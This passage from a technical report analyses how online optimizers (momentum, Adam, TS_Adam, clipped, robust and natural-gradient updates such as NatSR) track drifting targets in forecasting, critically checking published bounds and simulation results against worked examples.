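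Momentum's advantage mostly disappears when gradients are noisy, as they are for an online forecaster. Yuan, Ying and Sayed (2016), in *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning*, proved that momentum with learning rate η follows nearly the same path as gradient descent with learning rate η/(1 − β). The squared distance between the two paths is of order η^1.5 at every step, while the squared distance of either path from the minimum settles at order η. With small learning rates, the two methods are therefore much closer to each other than to the minimum. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, a β not too close to 1 and a fixed minimum. Signal-processing researchers had found parts of this result earlier. For example, Roy and Shynk reported in 1990 that momentum gave no significant gain in speed when both methods settled at the same error.

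### The 2026 bound for a moving target

Sahu and colleagues extended the analysis to a minimum that moves. For momentum, their bound on the expected squared tracking error after t steps is a constant times

exp(−ημt/(1 − β)) × (initial squared error)/(1 − β)² + σ²η/(μ(1 − β)) + (2 + β)²Δ²/(μ²η²)

The three terms again come from the starting position, noise and lag. Compared with gradient descent at the same η, momentum multiplies the noise term by 1/(1 − β) and the starting-position term by 1/(1 − β)². At β = 0.9, these factors are 10 and 100. The starting-position term also decays faster with momentum.

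The older result predicts the larger noise floor, because σ²η/(μ(1 − β)) is the floor for gradient descent at the rate η/(1 − β). The lag term, however, contains η rather than η/(1 − β), so the bound includes no reduction in lag from momentum's larger effective rate.

For a quadratic loss and a target that moves Δ in the same direction at every step, a short calculation gives the exact lag. Once the parameters keep pace with the target, their velocity is Δ. The velocity rule then requires Δ = βΔ + ημ × lag, so

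lag = (1 − β)Δ/(ημ)

This lag equals that of gradient descent with learning rate η/(1 − β). The bound still holds here, but at β = 0.9 its lag term is more than 100 times the true squared lag. In this case momentum has no disadvantage beyond that of a larger learning rate.

### What the drifting-quadratic simulation measured

Sahu and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated target with 100 coordinates. The loss was half the squared distance to the target, so μ = L = 1, and the target moved 0.01 per step. Every gradient included Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. All methods started at the target, and the published errors are averages over 20 runs after 5,000 steps.

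In each setting, all methods used the same η, so heavy-ball momentum had a higher effective rate than gradient descent in every comparison. The table splits the expected error into squared lag and noise. The lag comes from the formula above, and the noise comes from an exact formula that Sahu and colleagues derive for heavy-ball momentum on a quadratic loss.

| Setting | Method | Effective rate | Squared lag | Noise | Published error |
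|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1, β = 0.9, σ² = 0.8 | Gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.21 | 4.29 |
| | Heavy-ball | 1 | 0.00 | 41.08 | 40.67 |
| η = 0.01, β = 0.9, σ² = 0.8 | Gradient descent | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.47 |
| | Heavy-ball | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.01 | 3.90 |
| η = 0.01, β = 0.5, σ² = 0.1 | Gradient descent | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| | Heavy-ball | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Heavy-ball momentum has an error of 40.7, compared with 4.3 for gradient descent. Noise accounts for almost all of momentum's error, because its effective rate of 1 is far too high for gradients this noisy. Gradient descent at that rate would do even worse, with an error of about 80. Sahu and colleagues attribute the deterioration at high β to inertia, meaning that momentum lags the target, but the calculated lag in this setting is almost zero.

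At an equal effective rate the difference disappears, and momentum has the lower error. With σ² = 0.8, heavy-ball momentum at η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 has an error of 3.9, while gradient descent at η = 0.1 has 4.3. Gradient descent doesn't use β, so the published table has four separate results for that setting, ranging from 4.04 to 4.29. Momentum's error is below all four, and the same is true at the two lower noise levels. The exact formula predicts an advantage of about 5% for momentum.

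Momentum had a lower error than gradient descent at η = 0.01 and β = 0.5 for the same reason. The learning rate of 0.01 was too low for this drift, and momentum effectively doubled it. Gradient descent with a learning rate of about 0.034 would have an error of roughly 0.26, lower than either published figure.

The result also depends on whether the drift has a consistent direction. Sahu and colleagues describe the target's path as a random walk, but that would give gradient descent an error of about 0.055 in this setting, rather than the published 1.04. The published figures fit a target that keeps moving in one direction. In a second set of runs, with drift drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, the errors do fit a random walk and the ranking reverses, with an error of 0.056 for gradient descent and 0.103 for heavy-ball momentum. When the drift has no consistent direction, there is little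 lag to remove, so momentum's higher effective learning rate mainly adds noise.

Gradient descent also did better than momentum in three further simulations, which used linear regression, logistic regression and a two-layer network with 13,057 parameters. Its tracking error was 0.17 against momentum's 0.49 in the easier regression, and its prediction error was 28.3 against 30.2 in the easier network task. Both methods again used the same η, with β = 0.9, so momentum's effective learning rate was ten times as large. These results are a reason not to add momentum without lowering η, but they don't show that momentum is worse when η is chosen for it.

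### The delay that remains

Sahu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on dynamic regret, which they interpret as a period of unavoidable lag. In the part of the proof that concerns lag, the minimum alternates between two points, staying at each for about as long as momentum needs to respond, which is about (1 − β)/(ημ) steps. At a fixed η, this time falls as β rises, so this lag alone doesn't put momentum at a disadvantage.

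The disadvantage comes from a condition on the learning rate. The lower bound covers only rates below a constant times (1 − β)²/L, which makes the response time at least of order L/(μ(1 − β)). The upper bound has a similar cap, μ(1 − β)²/(4L²). With μ = L = 1 and β = 0.9, this cap is 0.0025, and the response at that rate takes about 40 steps. But on a quadratic loss with curvature 1, heavy-ball momentum is stable up to η = 2(1 + β), or 3.8. The theorem does not cover rates between 0.0025 and 3.8, or any of the simulated settings with β = 0.9.

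Some delay remains at any learning rate η. On a quadratic loss, the error of heavy-ball momentum has two components. Each step multiplies them by factors whose product is β, so at least one factor has magnitude √β or more. In the long run, the error therefore needs at least 13 steps to halve with β = 0.9, and about 138 with β = 0.99. This lower bound on the delay is of order 1/(1 − β) and is weaker than the published one because it doesn't involve L/μ.

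The table below compares three methods on the jump and outlier from the exponential smoothing example. All three have an effective rate of 0.1. The first five rows give the remaining gap after a lasting jump of 20.

| | Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | Heavy-ball, η = 0.05, β = 0.5 | Heavy-ball, η = 0.01, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 update | 18.0 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| After 5 updates | 11.8 | 12.8 | 17.4 |
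| After 10 updates | 7.0 | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| After 20 updates | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| After 35 updates | 0.5 | 0.3 | −3.1 |
| Total squared error from the jump | 2,105 | 2,305 | 3,905 |
| After-effects of one outlier of 20 | 21.1 | 20.3 | 20.1 |

With β = 0.9, the forecast starts slowly, speeds up and then overshoots the new level by 3.1. Squared error from the jump is 86% higher than with gradient descent, while the after-effects of an outlier are only 5% smaller. With β = 0.5, the error from the jump is 10% higher. Yuan and colleagues' equivalence fails here because an effective rate of 0.1 isn't small compared with 1 − β. At lower effective rates, the forecast takes much longer to adjust than the velocity takes to build up, so the extra error shrinks.

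The claim that momentum is worse under drift therefore holds for abrupt jumps when β is high, but not for slow, steady drift at an equal effective rate. Sahu and colleagues suggest resetting the velocity after a regime change, which would remove its stale part, but leave the analysis of such rules to future work.

### Time-smoothed gradients in a load forecaster

In an earlier experiment, Aydore, Zhu and Foster (2019) tested gradient averaging on electricity demand. Their update, proposed in *Dynamic Local Regret for Non-convex Online Forecasting*, uses a weighted average of the last w gradients, with smaller weights on older ones. The algorithm reuses past gradients as first computed, so each update needs only one new gradient. An older method recomputes all w gradients at the current parameters, which takes more time and evaluates the current model on old data.

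The older method relies on the kind of window-averaged criterion that Hallak showed can reward a failure to adapt. In Aydore and colleagues' example, the target takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and lagging forecasts of 1, 1.5 and 2 score better on this criterion than perfect ones. Their own measure ranks the two correctly, but it still sums the gradients before taking the length of the sum, so forecasts that are alternately too high and too low can also score well.

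Aydore and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, on hourly load data from a 2014 forecasting competition. The model forecast three quantiles of the next day's load, and they updated it one month of data at a time, making a single pass over each month. The lowest cumulative losses were 14,585 for the new method, 14,595 for the older one and 14,612 for plain online gradient descent. These differ by less than 0.2%, which the researchers call a likely statistical tie.

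The methods differed more in how sensitive they were to the learning rate. Time-smoothed updates worked over a wide range of rates, while plain gradient descent oscillated at high rates and momentum was even less stable. The time-smoothed method is a form of momentum when its window covers the whole series, so the difference in stability between the two is surprising. Scaling probably explains much of it. The time-smoothed update divides by the sum of its weights, so its effective rate remains η, whereas the usual form of momentum raises the rate to η/(1 − β).

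Retraining from scratch on all data each month gave the best accuracy and took the most computation. However, the experiment provides little evidence about tracking, because Aydore and colleagues scored the model after every update on the same later test period. They also reduced the learning rate in proportion to 1/√t, to 13% of its initial value after 60 updates.

### Adam line by line

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, adds a separate scale for each parameter. It stores two averages, m and s, which both start at zero. At step t it performs the following operations on every parameter:

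1. Compute the gradient g from the new observation.
2. Update the average gradient (the first moment): m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁)g.
3. Update the average squared gradient (the second moment): s = β₂ × old s + (1 − β₂)g².
4. Correct both averages for having started at zero: m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and ŝ = s/(1 − β₂ᵗ).
5. Move the parameter: new value = old value − η × m̂/(√ŝ + ε).

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The factor 1 − β₁ in the second line keeps m on the scale of a single gradient, so a higher β₁ doesn't raise the effective rate as it does in heavy-ball momentum. The correction in the fourth line matters mostly at the start. After one step, s is 0.001 × g², and dividing by 1 − 0.999 restores it to g². ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √ŝ in the last line makes the update depend on the gradient's size relative to recent gradients, which usually keeps the update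 norm within limits.

The average m covers roughly the last 10 steps, and s roughly the last 1,000. Suppose gradients have long had size 0.01 with random signs, and then demand jumps and every gradient becomes 1. Within a few steps m responds, but s still mostly reflects the quiet period. A constant gradient normally produces updates of η, but here the first update after the jump is 3.0η, and the updates grow to 6.5η by the twelfth step. These larger updates are useful if the regime has really changed, but they can also make the parameters overshoot.

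A single outlier has a longer effect. If only one gradient is 1 and the following ones return to size 0.01, the square of the large one remains in s. Adam's steps on ordinary gradients are then about 30% of their former size, and after another 1,000 updates they are still only 46%. One faulty meter reading can move the forecast and then slow its correction for weeks.

### Adam's instability after abrupt changes

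In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the first of these effects in an extreme case. They trained a small network to memorize random labels for images of handwritten digits, then continued training it on new random labels for the same images. With default settings, Adam soon diverged. Most of the hidden units stopped responding to their inputs, and the network failed on a task that a freshly initialized network could learn perfectly.

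Lyle and colleagues trace the failure to m updating faster than s. Once the network has memorized the labels, its gradients are tiny. New labels make them large, and m, the numerator of Adam's update, grows quickly while the denominator, set by s, is still small. Using a larger ε and decaying the second moment faster prevented the collapse.

In the numerical example above, lowering β₂ to 0.9 keeps every update after the jump at or below η. Raising ε to 0.1 reduces the peak from 6.5η to 3.6η, but it also makes Adam's response to an ordinary steady gradient of 0.01 eleven times smaller, so the model adapts more slowly in quiet periods. Forecasting series rarely change as completely as these labels did, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible but does not measure how often it occurs.

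### Four sources of error in a bound for Adam

*Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) derives a tracking bound for Adam that divides the error into four sources. In the table, R is the largest distance between any two allowed parameter vectors, and d is the number of parameters. The expressions omit constants, logarithmic factors and temporary effects of Adam's two averages.

| Source | Contribution to the squared error |
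|---|---|
| Starting position | (1 − ημ/2)ᵗ × initial squared error |
| Drift | Δ²/(μ²η²) |
| Averaging of gradients | β₁²L²R²/(μ²ε²) + (1 − β₁)dσ²/((1 + β₁)μ²ε²) |
| Changes in the scaling | (1 − β₂)(L²R² + dσ²)²/(μ²ε⁴) |

Here μ measures how steeply the gradient changes after Adam rescales it, so it differs from the curvature μ in the earlier bounds. The proof assumes that the rescaled gradient always leads back toward the minimum.

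Raising β₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the noise factor in the averaging error, (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), from 0.33 to 0.05, but it increases the factor for out-of-date gradients, β₁², from 0.25 to 0.81. A higher β₂ makes the scaling steadier in the long run but slower to adjust at first. A larger ε reduces the averaging and scaling terms and allows a higher learning rate, although μ also changes with ε. The benefit of a larger ε is consistent with the remedy that Lyle and colleagues found.

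These are upper bounds, and they are very loose at ordinary settings. The theorem requires η ≤ με²/(4L²), which is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ when ε = 10⁻⁸ and μ = L = 1, while a typical learning rate for Adam is 0.001. With the same ε and L, even the most favorable possible μ raises the limit only to ε/(4L), or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

The term for out-of-date gradients is also too large to be informative. Adam's rescaling multiplies a gradient by at most 1/ε, so μ can't exceed L/ε and the term is at least β₁²R². R is the largest possible distance, so no squared error can exceed R². With β₁ = 0.9, this term alone is at least 81% of that maximum for every ε, before counting the omitted constant. The bound identifies possible sources of Adam's error under drift, but it can't be used to predict how large the errors will be or whether gradient descent would do better. Sahu and colleagues leave lower bounds for Adam to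 future work. They also bound the average size of a rescaled gradient for losses that need not be convex, and that bound has similar terms.

### Adam and gradient descent in four simulations

The more direct evidence in *Adapt or Forget* comes from four simulated problems. The first is least squares, which is convex. In the second, a neural network learns to imitate another network that drifts. The third is phase retrieval, which estimates a vector from squared measurements that hide its sign. The fourth is matrix factorization, which approximates a changing matrix by the product of two smaller ones. In each problem the target followed a random walk, once with high drift and low noise and once with low drift and high noise.

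In all four problems, gradient descent did better when drift dominated and Adam did better when noise dominated. The comparison used squared tracking error for least squares. For the other three problems, it used a measure of the remaining gradient, which can be small even when the forecasts are poor.

Adam's scaling probably explains part of this pattern. When noise dominates the gradients, √ŝ is close to σ, so Adam's effective rate is roughly η/σ and falls as noise rises. The best rate for gradient descent also falls with noise, in proportion to σ^(−2/3), so Adam adjusts in the right direction. Faster drift requires a higher rate, but when drift leaves the model further behind, the gradients grow and Adam lowers its effective rate.

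The simulation design may have favored Adam in the noisy cases, because noise increased over time in three of the four problems and a fixed learning rate for gradient descent becomes less suitable as noise grows. The simulations support preferring Adam when noise is high or changing, but they don't establish the ratio of drift to noise at which an operator should switch optimizers.

### TS_Adam and the size of early steps

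Dong and Wu (2026), in *Rethinking Adam for Time Series Forecasting*, propose a one-line change to Adam meant to help it follow drift. Their variant, TS_Adam, omits the bias correction of the second moment, so it divides by √s instead of √ŝ. It still corrects the first moment and adds no settings to tune.

Because s starts at zero, leaving it uncorrected makes the denominator too small and the early steps larger. For the same gradients, the ratio of a TS_Adam step to an Adam step is 1/√(1 − β₂ᵗ), if ε is negligible. With β₂ = 0.999, this ratio falls from 32 at the first step to 3.2 at step 100, 1.26 at step 1,000 and 1.03 at step 3,000. With a constant gradient, Adam's corrected step is exactly η from the beginning, which counts against Dong and Wu's argument that the correction keeps Adam's steps too small for an extended period. TS_Adam is better described as Adam with a learning rate that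 starts high and falls toward its normal value.

Dong and Wu tested TS_Adam on three neural forecasters. MICN uses convolutions at several time scales, PatchTST is a transformer that divides the series into short patches, and SegRNN is a recurrent network that processes the series in segments. The data were four series of electricity transformer readings (ETT), plus hourly electricity consumption (ECL) and weather measurements. The table gives the mean squared error with Adam and then with TS_Adam, averaged over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps and over three runs.

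| Data | MICN | PatchTST | SegRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (hourly) | 0.569 → 0.441 | 0.457 → 0.447 | 0.473 → 0.440 |
| ETTh2 (hourly) | 0.581 → 0.533 | 0.378 → 0.373 | 0.384 → 0.377 |
| ETTm1 (15 minutes) | 0.407 → 0.382 | 0.397 → 0.393 | 0.470 → 0.447 |
| ETTm2 (15 minutes) | 0.352 → 0.346 | 0.283 → 0.282 | 0.291 → 0.288 |
| ECL | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.225 → 0.222 | 0.227 → 0.214 |
| Weather | 0.268 → 0.263 | 0.257 → 0.254 | 0.252 → 0.251 |

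TS_Adam had the lower error in all 18 comparisons, but most of the gains were small, ranging from 0.4% to 2.2% for PatchTST. The paper reports an average reduction of 12.8% for MICN on the four ETT series, although the reductions in its table average just under 10%. After correction for multiple comparisons, the advantage over Adam was statistically significant on three of the six data sets. On M4, a collection of 100,000 mostly short series, TS_Adam reduced the MASE from 3.17 to 2.53 with MICN and from 2.00 to 1.97 with SegRNN.

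The largest gain, 22% for MICN on ETTh1, may be partly due to a poor Adam baseline. Yogi, another variant of Adam, had an error of 0.457 with the same model and data, close to TS_Adam's 0.441. Adam's error fell from 0.569 to 0.540 when Dong and Wu added random noise to the data, and to 0.514 when they added outliers. These changes should make forecasting harder, so Adam was probably overfitting the original data or had unsuitable settings.

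Dong and Wu ran all optimizers under identical settings, which is probably unfair to plain gradient descent. It usually needs a much higher learning rate than Adam, and its error in the same test was 0.940. They did vary the learning rate for Adam and TS_Adam, and TS_Adam stayed ahead in most combinations, with the largest gains at the highest rate. This counts against the simplest explanation, that Adam's rate was too low. But they compared the two at equal values of η rather than each at its best value. Changing the schedule by which the rate declined didn't eliminate TS_Adam's advantage either, though none of the schedules reproduced its large first steps.

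The pattern across data sets also gives a reason to doubt that adaptation to drift explains the gains. When Dong and Wu divided each series into trend, seasonal and residual parts, ETTh1 and ETTm1 had almost the same proportions of each. Yet the average gain across the three models was 10.5% on ETTh1 and 4.0% on ETTm1. One clear difference is that ETTh1 is hourly and has a quarter as many observations per day, so a pass over the same period takes fewer updates and the enlarged early steps make up more of the training. Dong and Wu attribute the larger gains to data set size, because they expect adaptability to matter more on smaller data sets.

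None of these tests involved online updating. Dong and Wu trained each model on the first 60% or 70% of the series and kept its weights fixed during the test period, so no optimizer had to respond to a change there. They also measured regret by comparing the loss on this fixed test set with that of the best single set of weights found during training, which doesn't measure tracking. An online forecaster that updates every half hour reaches step 3,000 after about nine weeks. From then on, TS_Adam and Adam take almost the same steps, so TS_Adam offers practically no benefit when a new tenant moves in during the third month. Resetting the optimizer's averages after each detected change would bring back the large steps, but Dong and Wu did not test that.

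## Theory: putting a limit on the size of an update

If demand is 100 and a faulty meter reports 2,000, an update based on squared-error loss moves the estimated level 100 times as far as a reading of 119 would. A lower learning rate shrinks both moves but leaves their ratio the same. Limiting the update norm reduces the ratio, but it also slows adaptation when a large error reflects a real change in demand.

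### The speed limit

Suppose each update has norm at most B. One outlier can then move the parameters by at most B. But if the best parameters jump by a distance D, the model needs at least D/B updates to reach them. If the best parameters keep moving in one direction by more than B per step, the model never catches up.

The table shows the exponential smoothing example with a limit of B = 2. With η = 0.5, the limit takes effect when the error exceeds 4.

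| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.5, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error from a jump of 20 | 2,105 | 533 | 1,541 |
| After-effects of one outlier of 20 | 21 | 133 | 5 |
| Squared error per reading from noise of variance 1 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The limited forecaster does better than the slow one after both the jump and the outlier. No fixed learning rate can match it. A fixed rate of about 0.026 would keep the after-effects of the outlier equally small, but its squared error after the jump would total about 7,700. Because the limit almost never affects ordinary noise, the limited forecaster's loss there is 0.28 higher per reading than the slow one's, as the last row shows. Leaving outliers aside, its total loss is therefore lower only if such a jump occurs at least once every 2,000 readings or so, which is six weeks of half-hourly data.

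When demand rises steadily, a forecaster with an update limit of 2 has a lag that levels off only if the rise is at most 2 per reading. If demand rises by 1 per reading, the limit never takes effect and the lag settles at 2. If demand rises by 3 per reading, the forecaster without a limit settles at a lag of 6, while the limited one falls behind by another 1 at every reading and is about 48 too low after a day.

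### Clipping, Huber loss and proximal updates

Gradient clipping shortens any update longer than B to length B and keeps its direction. The Huber loss instead limits how much the error can affect the update. It is quadratic for errors up to a threshold k and linear beyond it, so its slope never exceeds k. When the model estimates only a single level, the two methods are identical, and the limit of 2 in the table corresponds to k = 4.

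Clipping and the Huber loss differ once the forecast depends on inputs. If a model forecasts demand as a weight times the temperature, the gradient is proportional to the error times the temperature. A sensor that reports 500 degrees instead of 5 makes the gradient 100 times larger even after the Huber loss has capped the error, while clipping still limits the size of the update to B.

Both methods can bias the forecast if the noise is skewed. Suppose demand is 99 in nine half hours out of ten and 119 when the oven is on, so the mean is 101. A forecast of 100 is 1 too low on average. If the algorithm caps errors at 5, the average capped error is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, and the forecast moves down, away from the mean. With small steps it settles near 99.6. That may suit an operator who wants the typical value, but not one who has to buy the right total amount of electricity.

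de Punder, Dimitriadis and Lange (2024), in *Expected Kullback-Leibler-based characterizations of score-driven updates*, prove a condition that rules this out. For one parameter, clipping keeps the average update in the right direction if it affects less than a share g²/(g² + σ²) of updates, where g is the average gradient and σ² its variance. In the oven example this share is 1/37, or 2.7%, while the cap affects 10% of readings. Far from the target g is large, so the limit may apply to most updates without harm. Close to the target it has to apply rarely.

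A proximal update works differently. It chooses the parameters that minimize

loss on the latest observation + (distance moved)²/(2η)

When the model is a single level and the loss is half the squared error, a proximal update moves the forecast by η/(1 + η) times the error, where η is the step size. This fraction is always less than 1, so the update stays stable and the forecast can't overshoot the observation, however large η is. But the move is still proportional to the error, so a large enough outlier can shift the forecast by any amount.

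The difference between the ordinary and proximal updates matters most when the gradient changes steeply. Suppose a forecaster tracks the logarithm of an expected count, starting at 0 (an expected count of 1), and observes a count of 20. For a Poisson model, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the count minus the expected count. With η = 0.5, an ordinary step raises the logarithm to 9.5, which is an expected count of about 13,400. If the next count is also 20, the following step lowers the logarithm to about −6,660. For the first count, the proximal update instead solves x = 0.5(20 − eˣ), which gives x = 2.68 and an expected count of 14.6.

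*Gradient-based filtering under misspecification* (Donker van Heel, Lange and colleagues, 2025) proves error bounds for both kinds of update when the forecaster's model of the data is wrong. The bounds for the ordinary update require a small learning rate and a gradient that changes at a limited rate, while those for the proximal update require only weak conditions. The ordinary update met its conditions in two of nine simulated nonlinear settings. In the other seven, it became unstable, and sometimes diverged, when the true parameter was volatile enough. In a linear setting from Cutler and colleagues, the new bounds were up to a thousand times tighter than theirs.

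### Adam's step limit

Adam's scaling also limits each parameter's step separately. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) compares this to a trust region, an area around the current parameters within which the gradient is a reliable guide. The paper gives the limit as η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), or about 3.2η at the usual settings.

That figure is right for one huge gradient after a quiet period but too low for several in a row. In the example from the previous section, a lasting jump produced steps of up to 6.5η. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to Adam's two averages gives the actual limit,

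η(1 − β₁)/√((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

which is about 7.3η at the usual settings and exactly η if β₁ = β₂. The steps are normally much smaller. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, a 2025 analysis, describes a trust region that shrinks when noise dominates the gradient. If gradients have random signs, a typical step is about 0.23η.

An outlier can move a parameter much further than the limit on a single step. Suppose one gradient is 1,000 times the usual size. It moves the parameter by 3.2η immediately, then stays in the average gradient and keeps pushing the parameter in the same direction. The total move is about 32η, ten times the first step.

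The recovery described earlier also takes longer after larger outliers. A gradient G times the usual size shrinks later steps by a factor of roughly √(1 + (1 − β₂)G²). With G = 1,000, ordinary steps fall to 3% of their former size and need about 5,800 updates, or four months of half-hourly readings, to get back to half.

Adam limits the update to each parameter, so the limit on the norm of the whole update grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If all 100,000 weights of a small network move by η = 0.001, the update norm is 0.32.

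### The Student's t score

Squared error corresponds to the assumption that noise is Gaussian, which makes extreme errors almost impossible. The Student's t distribution allows for more of them. It has a scale s, which sets the size of typical errors, and degrees of freedom v, with lower values making extremes more common. Using the negative log-likelihood of this distribution as the loss gives an update to the level proportional to

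(v + 1)e/(vs² + e²)

where e is the forecast error. This expression is the score, meaning the gradient of the log-likelihood. With s = 1, it compares with the other losses as follows.

| Error | Squared error | Huber, k = 4 | Student's t, v = 5 | v = 50 | v = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 3.40 | 4.77 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 0.30 | 2.27 | 11.13 |
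| 100 | 100 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 4.77 |

The score peaks at an error of √v × s, where it equals (v + 1)/(2√v × s), and then falls toward zero as the error grows. With v = 5, an error of 20 moves the forecast less than an error of 2 does. This is appropriate when a meter is faulty, because an error 100 times the usual size carries practically no information about demand.

After a genuine jump, the forecaster wrongly treats the new readings as outliers too. Suppose v = 5, s = 1 and η = 0.5, and demand jumps by 20. The forecaster takes about 70 updates to bring the gap below √5, where the score peaks. It would take 27 with a Huber loss that has the same maximum slope, and four with squared error. D/B is therefore only the minimum number of updates, and the Student's t score takes many more. The time also grows with the square of the jump. A jump of 100 takes about 1,670 updates, or five weeks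 of half-hourly readings, and for most of that time the forecaster treats every reading as an outlier.

### Score-driven models and the natural gradient

Econometricians use the score to update parameters that change over time. A score-driven model assumes a distribution for the next observation and changes one or more of its parameters after each one:

new parameter = ω + b × old parameter + a × scaling × score

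For a Gaussian level, the score is e/s². If the score is scaled by s², with ω = 0 and b = 1, the model is exponential smoothing with learning rate a. Replacing the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution gives the robust version above. Creal, Koopman and Lucas introduced these models in 2013, as did Harvey separately. De Punder and colleagues cite a list of more than 400 publications on them.

The scaling usually comes from the Fisher information, the variance of the score under the model's own distribution. It measures how strongly a parameter affects the forecast distribution. Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari described in 1998, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. If the forecast is again a weight times the temperature x, with s = 1, an ordinary gradient step changes the weight by ηex and therefore the forecast by ηex². At 10 degrees and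 η = 0.5, the forecast changes by 50 times the error. The Fisher information is x², so the natural gradient step changes the forecast by ηe at any temperature.

A single reading doesn't contain enough information to invert this matrix for a network with thousands of weights. Practical methods add a constant τ to its diagonal (Tikhonov regularization), which also limits steps in directions about which the data provide little information.

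Urettini and colleagues treat the network's weights as the changing parameters of a score-driven model. With Fisher scaling, ω = 0 and b = 1, this model is natural gradient descent. Their method, Natural Score-driven Replay (NatSR), combines natural gradients with a Student's t loss, experience replay and a scale s that changes during use.

### NatSR's limit on the update

The central theorem states that, for a network with m outputs, the regularized natural gradient has a length of at most

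¼√((v + 1)(v + 3)m/(τv))

The proof multiplies two limits. The first is on the Student's t score of each output, which is at most (v + 1)/(2√v × s). The second is on the combined effect of the Jacobian, which is the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each weight, and the Fisher matrix, by which the method divides the gradient. A large Jacobian lengthens the ordinary gradient but also enlarges the Fisher matrix, and their combined effect is at most 1/(2√(κτ)), where κ = (v + 1)/((v + 3)s²). Multiplying the two limits cancels s.

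The table gives the bound for τ = 1. The second column is for a single output, and the third is for seven series forecast 24 steps ahead, or 168 outputs.

| Degrees of freedom v | m = 1 | m = 168 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 1.84 | 23.8 |
| 500 | 5.61 | 72.7 |

The bound grows in proportion to √v for large v and disappears in the Gaussian limit. For one output, lowering v can't reduce the bound below 0.68, but raising τ can make it as small as desired. The bound applies before multiplication by η.

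With an ordinary gradient, a Student's t loss, like the Huber loss, limits the effect of a bad target but not of a bad input. The natural gradient limits both because it rescales the update using the Fisher matrix. This argument doesn't depend on the Student's t distribution, since any loss with a bounded slope, including Huber, would give a similar bound.

The theorem covers the exact natural gradient for one observation. To save time, NatSR instead approximates the Fisher matrix, averages it over time and recomputes it only after unusually large losses or a fixed number of steps. The matrix may therefore not match the current Jacobian, so the cancellation in the proof no longer holds exactly. This leaves a weaker limit on the size of the update, the length of the ordinary gradient divided by τ.

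A finite bound doesn't guarantee useful learning either. When Urettini and colleagues reduced the regularization constant from 0.14 to 0.01, the forecast error exploded on all three series they tested, even though this loosens the bound by less than a factor of four at a given scale.

### One outlier against five large errors

The Student's t score responds slowly to a lasting jump as long as s stays small. NatSR therefore raises s when errors are larger than expected:

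new s² = s² + a × vs²(e² − s²)/(vs² + e²)

with a = 0.1 in the experiments. Since s cancels from the bound, raising it alone wouldn't loosen the limit. Urettini and colleagues therefore also make the regularization depend on it, with τ = τ₀(0.9/(1 + s²) + 0.1/s²), so that a larger scale means a smaller τ and a higher limit.

The table shows the rule worked by hand for a model with a single level, using v = 50 and τ₀ = 1. It assumes five consecutive errors of 20, as would occur after a jump if η were very small. The updates shown have not been multiplied by η.

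| Reading | s² before the reading | Limit on the update | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 48.9 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 79.1 | 16.4 | 9.5 |

An error of the same size moves the level more than six times as far at the fifth reading as at the first. The five updates sum to 32, but would have summed to 7.5 if s had stayed at 1.

If only the first reading is extreme and later errors have size 1, the level moves by 1.5 and s² rises to 5.4, then falls to 3.9 over the next four readings. With the higher scale, an error of 1 produces an update of 0.56 instead of 0.66, so ordinary noise isn't amplified. But the model becomes more vulnerable to a second outlier, which would move the level by 4.5 if it came immediately. Five faulty readings in a row would have the same effect as the first five readings after a genuine jump.

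The degrees of freedom also control how fast the scale can rise, because one reading can multiply s² by at most 1 + 0.1v. With v = 5 the maximum factor is 1.5, and five errors of 20 raise s² only to 7.1. The maximum factor is 6 with v = 50 and 51 with v = 500, so a single outlier can then remove most of the protection. Urettini and colleagues intended s² to rise gradually, but at the settings they used it does so only for moderate errors. Even so, they found NatSR too cautious on two data sets with large, lasting shifts.

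### What the optimality proposition proves

Urettini and colleagues also describe natural gradient descent as "information-theoretically optimal", based on a proposition that, for learning rates below a certain limit, the expected weights after an update are closer to the current best weights than the old weights were. This property is much weaker than optimality.

The proposition concerns the average of all the updates that might have happened, not the result of the one that did. Suppose the forecast of a level is off by 0.1 and the noise has variance 1. With squared error, the proposition allows any learning rate below 2. At η = 1 the expected new level is exactly right, but the actual new level equals the latest reading, so the expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. For the squared error to fall on average, the learning rate has to satisfy

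η < 2e²/(e² + r)

where e is now the error in the level and r the noise variance. This limit is 0.02 in the example, and 1.995 if the forecast is off by 20. de Punder and colleagues derive the same limit from a stricter criterion, which measures how well the updated distribution fits a fresh observation. The proposition ignores noise, so it can't help decide how large an update should be.

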